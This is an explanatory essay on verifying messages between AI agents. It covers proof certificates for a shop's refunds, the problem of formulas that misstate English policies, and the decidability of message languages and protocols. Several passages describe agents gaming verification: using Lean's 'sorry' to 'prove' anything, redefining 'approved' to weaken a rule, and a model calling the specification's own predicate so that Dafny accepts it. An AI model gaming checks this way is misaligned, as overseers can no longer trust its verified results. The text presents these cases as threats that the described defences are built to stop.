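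| Algorithm | Intermediate results | Days to a verified version | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 11 | 1 | 8.6 |
| Edmonds' blossom algorithm | 82 | 1 | 34.4 |
| Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test | 370 | 14 | 226.4 |
| Biconnected components | 134 | 123 | 74.1 |

The days are calendar days and include long periods when work had stopped. The list contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often the method fails. Still, checking a result can take minutes even when finding it took weeks.

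PC2 leaves as little as possible to prove for each call, because a customer can't wait two weeks for a refund. Developers prove general facts about a payment tool once and package them in a module, which each contract reuses with its own limits. The agent then has to prove only that its next payment respects those limits.

When a proof fails, B doesn't pay, and A can correct the request or the proof and try again. But B also refuses a valid refund if A's model can't find a proof for it. B can't tell from a failed proof whether the statement is false or just too hard for A to prove, so the shop needs a person to handle these cases.

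Koomullil puts the time to recheck a certificate at less than a tenth of a second in most cases. Creating one can take much more computation. Koomullil's rough upper estimate is 5 to 20 times the computation needed to generate the answer alone, mainly for certificates that need many extra model calls. Action certificates should add almost no computation, but Koomullil measured neither of these overheads.

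### What B still has to trust

The trusted base of a refund certificate has four parts:

| Component | What B relies on | How the refund could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets A prove that 120,000 ≤ 20,000 |
| State model | It contains every fact the rules need | It has no record of earlier refunds, so B pays twice |
| Executor | It does what the formal description says | It reads 12,000 cents as 12,000 dollars |
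| Link between model and world | The recorded values are accurate and current | Another agent has emptied the account since B read the balance |

Lean checks each proof with a small *kernel*, but B has to examine more than the kernel's result. Lean's placeholder `sorry` lets a developer compile an unfinished proof, so an agent could use it to "prove" anything. Koomullil therefore also has Lean list every axiom behind a proof, and rejects the proof if any axiom is neither one of three standard ones nor on a declared list.

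*ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system whose agents write proofs about real-time scheduling, takes similar precautions in Rocq, another proof checker. It doesn't treat successful compilation as evidence, because an agent may cheat. It keeps a copy of the original statement and rejects any proof containing commands that do anything except advance or inspect the proof. Nobody has formally verified this extra check, so a bug in it could let an invalid proof through even if Rocq's kernel is correct.

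An agent could also weaken a rule without changing its wording. If a contract requires refunds to be "approved", the agent could redefine "approved" to include every refund. Wesselink and colleagues prevent this by locking the reviewed contract together with all the definitions it uses, so any change needs a person's explicit consent.

B also has to make sure that no payment can bypass the check. Under PC2, the agent can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. Both parties use remote attestation, in which a computer certifies the software it is running, to confirm that they are dealing with the published Airlock program. They also record who is responsible for each remaining assumption, such as the accuracy of a tool's description, though this doesn't guarantee that the assumption is true.

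### Messages with no provable specification

Most of what agents tell each other has no formal specification to be proved against. No formula defines a fair apology to a customer or a promising explanation of a billing error. Even if one did, a proof would help only if the formula captured what people meant. Koomullil accepts that little in open-ended text can be certified beyond its form, and advises against using certificates for creative writing.

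But a rule can prevent a specific harm without defining a good message. The conditions on order 81 don't determine whether the customer deserves a refund, but under them nothing A writes in its note can make B pay $1,200. In the passport example, the contract likewise permits only one recipient, whatever reasons the agent has for choosing another.

This protection covers only harms that someone has thought to exclude, as Koomullil's rule for moving files shows. An agent could also satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing, so PC2 adds a goal to the prohibitions. The Airlock holds a €300 fee and releases it to the agency only when the agent proves that the contract's records show bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

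Some conditions need judgment, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The parties to a PC2 contract can appoint an "expert" for these, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The agent can then prove that a hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the family will like it. For conditions judged this way, the trusted base again includes the language model.

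In Lean4Agent, ordinary programs could test 89% of the conditions, which suggests that partial specifications can cover much of a structured task. This is weak evidence about free conversation, because a model wrote the conditions for a system designed to check them. Many of the conditions concern simple matters, such as whether a file path is valid or a list is empty.

The shop doesn't need a proof of A's note as long as B's payment software acts only on the certified fields. If B's own model uses the note to decide whether to request a refund, the certificate still limits the order and the amount, but it doesn't protect B from being persuaded to pay a refund the customer isn't owed.

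## Does the checked formula mean what the words meant?

A certificate can prove that a refund obeys the shop's formal rules, but the shop's managers wrote their policy in English, and someone had to translate it into formulas. Using a language model to translate natural language into a formal language is called *autoformalization*. The formulas may misstate the policy, and Lean can't detect this because it checks only the proof, not what the managers meant.

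### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose a clinical trial accepts patients who are at least 18, and a model writes this rule as "over 18". In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a developer can state the rule next to the code that has to obey it:

```
predicate Eligible(age: int) { age > 18 }

method Check(age: int) returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok == Eligible(age)
{
  ok := age > 18;
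}
```

The `ensures` line requires the method's answer to match the rule in the predicate for every possible age. Dafny proves that it does, so the program is verified even though it turns away every 18-year-old. If a developer corrected the last line to `age >= 18`, Dafny would reject the program, because the code and the rule would differ at 18.

A formal rule can also require too little. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The paper's test set has 182 Dafny examples in which the specification and its English description do not match, and all 182 pass verification.

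### Why no program can compare a sentence with a formula

A solver can often decide whether two formulas are equivalent. It searches for a case in which one is true and the other false, such as an age of 18 for `age > 18` and `age >= 18`. If it proves that no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent. This works because the formal language defines what each formula means in every case.

An English sentence has no formally defined meaning, so someone has to write it as a formula before a solver can use it. The solver then checks the candidate against that formula, not against the sentence. A language model can judge directly whether the candidate matches the sentence, but this adds the model to the trusted base.

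A successful proof doesn't settle the question either. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." In their example, a compact set is a set of real numbers that is closed and bounded, such as all numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. They wrote three versions in Lean:

| What the Lean statement means | Provable? | Faithful? |
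|---|---|---|
| In a compact set that isn't empty, some point has a value at least as high as every point's | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without the condition that the set isn't empty | No, because it is false for the empty set | No |
| For every point in the set, some point has a value at least as high | Yes, by choosing the same point | No |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed. The last version has a proof, but it holds for any function, so it is unrelated to the original theorem. The version without "isn't empty" is closest to the English wording, but the faithful version has to include that condition, which the English leaves out because mathematicians take it for granted.

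A sentence can also have several legitimate readings. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, cite reviews of formalized texts in which up to 48% of sentences did. For the shop, "an employee approves every refund" could mean either of these:

```
∀r (refund(r) → ∃e (employee(e) ∧ approves(e, r)))
∃e (employee(e) ∧ ∀r (refund(r) → approves(e, r)))
```

The upper formula requires that each refund be approved by some employee, while the lower one requires that the same employee approve them all. If the managers meant the upper formula and B enforces the lower one, B will report a violation as soon as two employees share the approvals. Analyzing the sentence cannot show which formula the managers meant.

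### Two agents that read the same text

Developers sometimes have one model write a specification and another write the code, hoping that each will expose the other's mistakes. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested this with numeric eligibility criteria from clinical trials, such as age limits. One model, the Specifier, turned the criteria into a Dafny predicate, and another, the Implementer, wrote a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. Dafny then checked the method against the predicate, as in the age example.

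In a preliminary test, both agents received the same list of facts, which other software had extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 documents on the first attempt. Maji doesn't treat this as a success, because the agents had no opportunity to disagree. If the list had contained "over 18" by mistake, both would have copied it.

For the main experiment, each agent read the original text. The Implementer received the names and types of the variables in the Specifier's predicate, but not its limits. Maji ran four pairs of models on 96 documents:

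| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | Contradicted each other | One missed a condition | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 91 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% | 96 |

The percentages leave out documents for which an agent produced no usable output. For one trial, the agents wrote `age > 18` and `age >= 18`. For another, they wrote `age >= 18` and `age < 18`, so each formula admitted exactly the patients the other excluded. Agreement fell as the number of conditions increased. When GPT-4.1 mini played both roles, the agents agreed on 78.6% of documents with up to three conditions, 52.8% of those with four to seven, and 2 of the 13 with eight or more.

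Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiment. The Specifier was told to read literally and not to infer limits, while the Implementer was told to work out what the trial's designers intended. Suppose a trial accepts "adults up to 65". The Specifier should write only `age <= 65`, and the Implementer should add `age >= 18`. Verification then fails even though both followed their instructions. The 59.3% for identical models therefore doesn't measure how often a model disagrees with itself when it does the same task twice.

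The two prompts also make it hard to compare the models. When Maji swapped GPT-4.1 mini and nano, agreement fell from 53.0% to 14.3%, but the swap also gave each model the other's prompt. Maji acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. The totals hardly changed when Maji repeated the experiment twice, but outcomes for individual documents were less stable. With the newest pair, only 51% of documents had the same outcome in all three runs.

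Agreement wasn't always independent. In one case, GPT-4.1 nano wrote a method that called the Specifier's predicate instead of applying its own limits. In the age example, this would mean replacing the last line with `ok := Eligible(age)`. Such a method matches the predicate whatever the predicate contains, so Dafny accepts it. Without this case, agreement for that pair falls from 14.3% to 13.2%. Maji searched only for direct calls of this kind, so a less obvious shortcut could have gone undetected.

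Agents can agree independently and still be wrong. Maji had no reference answers, so two agents that misread a sentence in the same way would count as a success. In one document, the agents agreed on a set of conditions that no patient could meet. If the shop had two models formalize its refund policy, a disagreement would be a good reason to review the policy, but an agreement would be much weaker evidence that both had understood it.

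### Four ways to test a translation

Other researchers test a translation by turning either the sentence or the formula into something easier to compare. Mohammad and Sheikh derive *semantic probes* from the sentence, simpler statements that should or shouldn't follow from it. Amster and colleagues translate the formula back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do the same and then translate the English into a new formula. Clark and Katz derive formulas from the sentence with a hand-written grammar instead of a language model.

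| Test | What it compares | What does the comparison | Main result | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic probes, Mohammad and Sheikh | What follows from the formula and what should follow from the sentence | Lean's automatic provers | Found 89.6% of planted errors, with false alarms on 3% of faithful formulas | A model chose revealing probes and formalized them correctly |
| Back-translation, Amster and colleagues | The sentence and an English description of the formula | A language model | Right on 88% to 93% of pairs, averaged over faithful and unfaithful ones | The description is accurate and the model notices any difference |
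| Roundtrip, Amrollahi and colleagues | The formula and a new formula made from its English description | A solver | The formulas matched for 79% to 86% of rules after repair | The two formulas don't share a mistake |
| Grammar, Clark and Katz | The formula and readings derived from the sentence | A solver | Verdicts matched the reference for 99.7% to 100% of translations | People intend the readings that the grammar allows |

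These percentages measure different things on different texts, so they don't rank the methods.

A probe for the trial's age rule could be "an 18-year-old may take part". This follows from `age >= 18` but not from `age > 18`, so it exposes the mistake. To find useful probes, Mohammad and Sheikh make a known change to the original sentence, such as dropping a condition, and ask a model for statements that distinguish the two versions. They also test which probes imply the formula, because a formula that is too strong still implies everything the sentence does and would otherwise be missed.

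The probes found 89.6% of the errors that fixed rules had planted in Lean statements. A language model that judged the same statements directly found 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. The paper needs some caution because its figures conflict. In the abstract, Lean's type check finds 41.2% of the errors, but in the results table it finds 11.4% and attempted proofs find 41.2%. The results on 384 translations written by a model are more reassuring, because the probes agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

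The choice of probes matters more than Mohammad and Sheikh suggest. They describe one error as undetectable by any probe. A model had stated a theorem about groups for monoids, which are like groups except that their elements needn't have inverses. According to the theorem, a structure-preserving map that sends only the neutral element to the neutral element never sends two different elements to the same element. This is false for monoids. For example, addition sends each pair of non-negative whole numbers to its sum. Only (0, 0) goes to 0, but (1, 2) and (2, 1) both go to 3. A probe about addition would have exposed the error.

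### Translating the formula back into English

In claimcheck, the model that describes the formula is not given the original requirement. Amster and colleagues give the example of a program that should remove the first element of a list, but whose formal specification describes a list without its last element. If the model had just read "remove the first element", it might be biased toward that reading of the specification and miss the wrong index. Given only the specification, it writes that the last element is missing, and a second model compares this description with the requirement.

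The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in Dafny, Lean and two other proof languages. About a third were faithful formulas that had been rewritten without changing the meaning, so a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing edits. Claimcheck scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than a single call to the same judging model with the same advice about what to look for. When the model describing the formal statement also saw the requirement, the share of unfaithful statements that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

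Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful Lean statements, while the single call caught 95.9%. A team that would rather review some good rules than enforce a bad one might prefer the single call for Lean statements. Claimcheck's advantage depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% in a single call without advice, and a version of claimcheck that also showed it the formula beat a single call with the advice by at most about a point.

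Amster and colleagues, however, cite an earlier test in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct judgment on Lean statements written by a model. Their own unfaithful examples come mostly from simple edits, such as negating the whole statement, and all the statements are short. Their results may not carry over to a twenty-page refund policy.

### When two formulas share a mistake

A roundtrip replaces the judging model with a solver, but the solver never sees the original sentence. Suppose a model leaves out half of the shop's policy:

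```
Policy:           Refunds need an employee's approval and can't exceed $200.
First formula:    amount ≤ 20000
Back in English:  A refund can't exceed $200.
New formula:      amount ≤ 20000
```

The solver correctly finds that the formulas are equivalent, but neither formula requires approval. Claimcheck would compare the English description with the policy and could detect the missing approval requirement. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat a match as evidence of faithfulness, not proof.

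A test of the method used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first, the formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they didn't match, a model diagnosed which of the three translations had gone wrong and repaired it, for up to three rounds. These repairs raised the share of matches to between 79% and 86%.

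The increase overstates how much the formulas improved. If the model locates the error in the English description or the new formula, the repair leaves the first formula, which a developer would use, unchanged. About three-quarters of Claude's diagnoses on traffic rules located the error in one of those two places. GPT-5.2 nearly always located it in the first formula, largely because the prompt instructed it to examine that translation first.

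To see whether a match predicts faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate, smaller language model to compare each rule with its English description. It rated the meanings as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas still didn't match after repair. One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing the solver's results. In this small sample, 13 of the 14 formulas that had passed were fully faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed.

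### Readings from a grammar

FOL-Proof avoids mistakes that language models share by taking its reference formulas from the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand. The grammar produces the possible structures of a sentence, and ordinary software turns each one into logical formulas. For "an employee approves every refund", this process would produce both formulas given earlier. A solver then checks whether the model's translation is equivalent to any of the reference formulas. If the search is incomplete or the software can't handle a construction, FOL-Proof gives no verdict.

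Clark and Katz tested it on sentences from four sets of reasoning problems, translated by three small language models. It did much better than the language-model methods they compared it with, but those methods used the same small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Using a stronger model as the judge might have narrowed the gap.

A few of FOL-Proof's errors would matter to the shop. It accepted "no A is P" as a translation of sentences such as "some A is not P", because the grammar allows that reading. It could likewise accept "no refund is approved" as a translation of "some refund is not approved". Clark and Katz note that speakers rarely intend this reading, but report that accuracy rises to 100% if such cases count as ambiguous. For a payment rule, a reading that almost nobody intends should count as an error.

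The method also needs preparation for each field. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write rules that match the grammar's output to each problem set's vocabulary, and they tested these rules on some of the same problems. The logic has no arithmetic, so it can't express a $200 limit in the usual sense. It suits short, regular sentences much better than a real refund policy.

### Asking about one concrete case

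The shop's managers can say what they meant, but they may not be able to read the formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that finds a case where two likely translations differ and asks the user about it. For the trial, the question would amount to "Can an 18-year-old take part?" The answer determines whether the formula should be `age > 18` or `age >= 18`.

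Monty translates statements about Java programs into formulas. In one example, a developer writes that if a position in a list is valid, the list will contain the new element there after the insertion. A language model proposes several formulas. Monty has each one described in English, and a model compares the description with the developer's statement clause by clause. One formula scores low in this comparison because it requires the position to be less than the list's length, which excludes insertion at the end, where the position equals the length.

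Monty also runs the program on automatically generated inputs to check whether each formula holds. It keeps both the best-scoring formula that the program satisfies and the best-scoring one that the program violates, since a violation may come from the bug that the developer wants to find. It then uses a concrete case to ask the user to choose between the two.

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 translation tasks. With a 32-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. But the questions were answered by a program that knew the right formula, while real users may misread a case or be unsure what they want. Asking a question also helps only if one of the candidate formulas is right. If every candidate for the refund policy omits the approval, the user can't select a correct one.

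### Sufficient and necessary formulas

A formula that doesn't match the policy exactly can still be safe to use, depending on whether it allows too much or too little. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) call a formula *sufficient* for an intent if everything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the intent, and *necessary* if everything that satisfies the intent also satisfies the formula.

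```
F is sufficient for the intent S:   F → S
F is necessary for the intent S:    S → F
```

For a trial that accepts patients aged at least 18, with ages in whole years, this gives:

| Formula | Sufficient? | Necessary? | If an agent enforces it | If an agent relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age > 18` | Yes | No | It refuses 18-year-olds but admits no minors | It wrongly assumes that no patient is 18 |
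| `age >= 18` | Yes | Yes | It admits the right patients | It assumes exactly what the rule promises |
| `age >= 16` | No | Yes | It admits some minors | Its assumption is true but weaker than it could be |

An agent enforcing a rule needs a sufficient formula so that it doesn't let through anything the rule forbids, while an agent relying on others to follow the rule needs a necessary one so that it doesn't assume more than the rule guarantees. In the shop, B enforces the refund policy before it pays, and an accounting agent might later rely on the policy to assume that every refund in the records was approved. If the policy exempts refunds under $10, B can safely require approval for those too, but the accounting agent would be wrong to assume that all refunds paid by other agents were approved.

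Acar and Goldweber look for such formulas by having a language model propose several translations and a solver order them from strictest to most permissive. One of their examples is the policy that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A strict translation requires both a certificate that identifies the sender and a signed token that authorizes payments. A looser one requires only the certificate, and the loosest accepts any valid credential.

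The search for a formula that is safe to enforce starts with a strict translation that a language model has judged sufficient. The model then judges whether the additional requests that a looser translation would admit also satisfy the policy. In the example, these are requests with a certificate but no token. If the service handles credit cards and has to show that each sender may make payments, the model should answer no, and the search stops at the strict formula. The search for a necessary formula runs from permissive to strict instead.

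If the model wrongly answers no, the service gets a stricter rule than it needs. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the chosen formula is safe if the model never gives a wrong yes, however poor the proposed translations are. They can't prove that the model meets this condition.

Acar and Goldweber, who both work for Amazon's cloud service, tested the search on security rules for that service. Experts judged the formula it chose safe in all 20 cases. Choosing the most common translation instead gave an unsafe formula in 5 of the 20. Asking the same model about each translation separately also gave an unsafe formula in 5, and in another 6 the model rejected every translation. Acar and Goldweber then ran the search on 152 more rules, had a language model flag suspicious results, and inspected those by hand. They found three unsafe formulas, so the model used in the search does sometimes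 say yes when it shouldn't. There may be more, because they didn't inspect the unflagged results.

### Ten translations in a row

When several agents work on one task, they may translate more than once. For example, one agent turns a customer's email into a formal request, a second explains the request in English to a third, and the third writes a new formula from that explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a task involves ten such translations and each has a 0.95 probability of being faithful, independently of the others.

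```
P(all ten are faithful) = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60
```

If a task requires ten translations, each faithful 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one translation changes the meaning in about 40% of tasks. A perfect proof checker at the end doesn't lower this rate, because it checks only the last formula. For all ten translations to be faithful in 95% of tasks, each would have to be faithful about 99.5% of the time. If the errors aren't independent, ten translations that are each faithful 95% of the time can all be faithful in anywhere from 50% to 95% of tasks.

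A good check on each translation helps a great deal. Suppose a check finds 90% of unfaithful translations and someone corrects them. The error rate per translation then falls from 5% to 0.5%, and all ten translations in a task are faithful about 95% of the time. But if the check also wrongly flags 3% of faithful translations, about a quarter of tasks will have at least one false alarm that someone has to deal with.

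Clark and Katz measured a similar drawback. They let a reasoning program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the translation of the question and of every premise. All the answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in three problem sets, because a single uncertified premise was enough to block an answer.

The shop can also reduce the number of translations. Its managers can have the refund policy formalized once, test the formula on concrete cases and give every agent the same approved version. The agents can then pass the formula and the record for order 81 to each other without restating them in English. Someone still has to translate the customer's email into the record, and that translation can be wrong.

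## How expressive can a message language be and still be checkable?

If the shop's agents exchange records and formulas instead of English, someone has to choose the formal language. In a richer language, A can tell B more, such as that every refund had an approver, without naming the approvers. But B may then need far more time to check a message, or may have no method that works for every message.

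The difficulty depends on whether B is checking that a message is well formed, that an exchange of messages can't get stuck, or that a message's content follows from information B already has. These checks get harder at different rates as the language becomes more expressive. For example, one-word messages are easy to recognize, but no algorithm can determine for every pair of simple programs exchanging them whether the programs will deadlock.

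### Recognizing a well-formed message

Computer scientists classify formats by the kind of grammar that describes them. A refund request could take these forms, from the simplest class to the most general:

```
Regular                       refund 81 12000
Deterministic context-free    (forward C (forward A (refund 81 12000)))
Context-free                  refund order 81 and order 82 if approved
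Context-sensitive             refund 81, items 7000 + 5000, total 12000
Unrestricted                  refund 81, amount = result of <program>
```

A program can check whether a message follows a *regular* format by moving between a fixed number of states, such as "expecting an order number". It reads each character once and needs the same small amount of memory however long the message is.

A parser with a fixed number of states can't check messages that nest without limit. Suppose A's request reaches B through other agents, and each wraps it in another pair of brackets. If any number of agents can do this, B's parser needs a stack. The parser adds an entry at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket. If it never has to guess which rule to apply, the format is *deterministic context-free*, and parsing still takes time proportional to the message's length. JSON's grammar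 belongs to this class.

A designer who allows any *context-free* grammar also allows ambiguous ones. In the example, "if approved" may apply to both orders or only to order 82, in which case B refunds order 81 without approval. The standard parsing methods for arbitrary context-free grammars take time that can grow with the cube of the message's length, so a message ten times as long can take a thousand times as long to parse.

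No context-free grammar can require that items of any size add up to the stated total. Such a rule needs a *context-sensitive* grammar. Recognition for this class is PSPACE-complete, which means a moderate amount of memory is enough but every known general method can take exponential time. The worst case is a poor guide to how hard this message is to check, though, because B's software can parse the record with a simple grammar and then add two numbers.

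In an unrestricted language, a message might be valid only if an attached program eventually returns an amount. B can run the program and accept the message once it has the amount. But because of the halting problem, no method can identify every message whose program never stops.

Comparing two formats is harder than recognizing one message. If A's developers change their format, they may want to know whether B will accept everything A can now send. An algorithm can always answer this for regular formats, but no algorithm can answer it for all deterministic context-free ones. An algorithm can still decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars describe exactly the same messages, but this too is undecidable for general context-free grammars.

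### The security argument for simple formats

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents an agent language that keeps every message in the deterministic context-free class. The reason for this restriction comes from *language-theoretic security*, an approach that Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and Locasto set out. It requires a receiver to check a whole message against a grammar before acting on any part of it. Software with checks scattered through its code may start to process a message its designers never expected. An attacker can sometimes steer such software from one unplanned state to another and make it perform unintended computations. Researchers call the result a "weird machine".

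For a complete check, the receiver needs a parser that always stops, which rules out unrestricted languages. With general context-free grammars, two parsers may interpret the same message differently. For example, B's validator might apply "if approved" to both orders while B's payment software applies it only to order 82. O'Connor cites a real case in which Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman used differences between parsers to attack X.509, the certificate system behind secure websites. A regular format would avoid the ambiguity, but it couldn't allow unlimited nesting.

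A simple grammar prevents disagreement about a message's structure but not about its values. JSON's grammar allows a record to contain the field "amount" twice, say with the values 120 and then 1200. Some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so B's validator could approve $120 while its payment software pays $1,200. The number `1e400` caused a similar disagreement between the two verifiers in Ghosh's tests of signed evidence. O'Connor uses one canonical spelling for messages that agents sign, but concedes that programs can still differ, for example in how they handle Unicode text.

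O'Connor's comparison of CBCL with MCP is uneven. O'Connor puts MCP in the unrestricted class because its tools can run arbitrary code, but leaves tools out when classifying CBCL. By syntax alone, MCP's JSON messages are deterministic context-free, like CBCL's. The security argument is a good reason to keep a format simple, but a simple format doesn't limit what a tool does after B accepts the message.

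### Predicting how an exchange unfolds

Two agents can get stuck even if every message is trivial to recognize. Brand and Zafiropulo (1983), in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, modeled each participant as a machine with finitely many states. Every pair of machines has a queue in each direction, which delivers messages in order and can hold any number of them. Their example is a user and a server:

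```
User:    READY  --send REQ-->       WAIT      --receive DONE-->  READY
         READY  --receive ALARM-->  REGISTER  --send ACK-->      READY
Server:  IDLE   --receive REQ-->    SERVICE   --send DONE-->     IDLE
         IDLE   --send ALARM-->     FAULT     --receive ACK-->   IDLE
```

Let A be the user and B the server. A requests a refund and waits until B has finished. While idle, B may detect a fault in itself and send an alarm, which A must acknowledge. If A sends a request just as B sends an alarm, each receives a message that the protocol has no rule for handling in its current state.

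Brand and Zafiropulo then add the two missing rules, so that A can receive an alarm while waiting and B can receive a request while faulty. They call the new protocol *well formed*, because it has a rule for exactly those messages that can arrive in each state. But it can still deadlock. After the same collision, A waits for B to finish the request and B waits for A to acknowledge the alarm, so neither sends anything again.

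A program can find this deadlock by listing every combination of machine states and queue contents. Each machine has three states, and each queue is either empty or holds one of two messages, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. But if queue length has no fixed limit, no algorithm can decide for every protocol whether a deadlock is possible, whether a certain message can ever arrive in a certain state, or whether the queues stay within some limit.

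An unlimited queue can serve as unlimited memory. Suppose agent B returns every symbol that agent A sends. A takes each symbol from the front of its incoming queue and puts it, perhaps changed, at the back of its outgoing queue. The circulating symbols then act like the tape of a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory. A designer can build the two agents so that they deadlock exactly when the simulated computation halts, so an algorithm that predicted every deadlock would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

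B can still check an exchange while it happens, because a monitor only has to compare the next message with the current state. But it becomes impossible in general to prove in advance that no exchange will get stuck.

### What each restriction excludes

The shop can make these questions decidable by limiting the length of the queues. A program can then search every possible situation, although the number of situations grows quickly with the limit. With up to 10 messages in each queue, the user and the server have about 38 million situations, and with up to 20 they have about 40 trillion. A limit also excludes conversations in which one agent may send any number of messages before the other reads them. For example, an agent could not forward customer complaints as they come in without ever waiting for an answer.

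Limiting only some queues may not make the questions decidable. Brand and Zafiropulo show that they are decidable for two machines if only one of the two queues is unlimited. With three or more machines, a single unlimited queue can make them undecidable, because the sender can also pass information to the receiver through a third machine. Designers can still search for errors up to a chosen queue length, but this can miss errors that occur only with longer queues.

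Some of the undecidable questions also become decidable if the queue can lose messages at any time, because the machines can no longer use it as reliable memory.

Session types restrict choices instead of queues. In the standard versions, one participant decides at each branch what happens next. This rules out the exchange between the user and the server, since either may start. To fit the exchange into a session type, the designer could have B report its status before each request. This prevents the collision, but B can no longer raise an alarm as soon as it finds a fault.

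The chart language of Bollig and colleagues also keeps unlimited queues and gives every decision one owner. Earlier researchers often started from an arbitrary chart and asked whether any deadlock-free set of programs could carry it out. In this language, such programs exist for every well-typed workflow, because projection adds control messages that carry each owner's decision to the other agents. The language also excludes B's spontaneous alarm and requires each workflow to have a fixed set of participants. If a customer might cancel a refund request at any moment, the workflow has to include set points for checking whether they have.

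### One added operator

Deciding whether one statement follows from another is a separate problem, even when the exchange has only one message. In the 1980s, Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque studied it for languages that describe types of things. One description *subsumes* another if the wording alone guarantees that everything that fits the second also fits the first. For example, "an order whose refunds are all approved" subsumes "an order whose refunds are all approved and small". If B may close any order that fits the first description, it may close one that A describes using the second.

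Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, compared two small languages that differ in one operator. The smaller language has only the first three operators below:

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AND | `(AND order disputed)` | A disputed order |
| ALL | `(ALL refund approved)` | Something whose refunds are all approved |
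| SOME | `(SOME refund)` | Something with at least one refund |
| RESTR | `(RESTR refund large)` | The attribute "large refund" |

Without RESTR, a program can decide subsumption in time that grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length. It first flattens nested ANDs and merges the ALL conditions on the same attribute. Then, for each part of the general description, it looks for a matching part in the narrower one.

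With RESTR, comparing the parts one at a time is no longer enough. Suppose a description of a customer contains these two conditions:

```
(ALL (RESTR order (SOME (RESTR refund large))) reviewed)
(ALL (RESTR order (ALL (RESTR refund large) disputed)) reviewed)
```

The upper condition requires a review of every order that has a large refund. The lower one requires a review of every order whose large refunds are all disputed. Together they require a review of every order, because an order with a large refund meets the upper condition, and an order without one meets the lower condition, since it has no large refund that could be undisputed.

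Neither condition alone implies this, so a program has to consider both cases. Each additional kind of refund can double the number of cases. Brachman and Levesque proved that a fast method for all such descriptions could also be used to decide quickly whether one formula of propositional logic implies another. Computer scientists strongly believe that no fast method for deciding this exists.

They called the jump from quadratic time a "computational cliff" and classified the larger language's problem as co-NP-complete. In *The Complexity of Concept Languages* (1995), Donini, Lenzerini and colleagues later classified it as PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it harder still.

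Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that a rich language is useful mainly because it lets a speaker leave things unsaid. For example, agent A might know that either payment 5001 or payment 5002 is the duplicate without knowing which. An ordinary database can't record this "or", because a payment is either in the table of duplicates or not. This restriction lets a program answer questions about the database by looking things up and counting, without considering alternative cases.

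### Three logics for a refund policy

The shop could write its refund rules in any of three common logics:

```
Propositional:  charged_twice_81 ∧ approved_81 → refundable_81
Datalog:        refundable(o) :- charged_twice(o), approved(o)
First-order:    ∀r (refund(r) → ∃e (employee(e) ∧ approves(e, r)))
```

*Propositional logic* treats each complete statement as a unit that is true or false. A can use it to tell B that one of two payments is the duplicate, but the shop needs a separate rule for every order. A program can always decide whether a conclusion follows by trying every combination of true and false. Thirty statements have about a billion combinations. Solvers usually need far fewer steps, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

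*Datalog* has rules with variables, so one rule covers all orders. A rule can also build on its own results:

```
reaches(x, y) :- transfer(x, y)
reaches(x, z) :- reaches(x, y), transfer(y, z)
```

With these two rules, B can work out whether money could reach a blocked account through any chain of transfers. 1,000 accounts form at most a million pairs, so a program that keeps adding conclusions eventually runs out of new ones. For a fixed set of rules, the running time grows polynomially with the number of facts.

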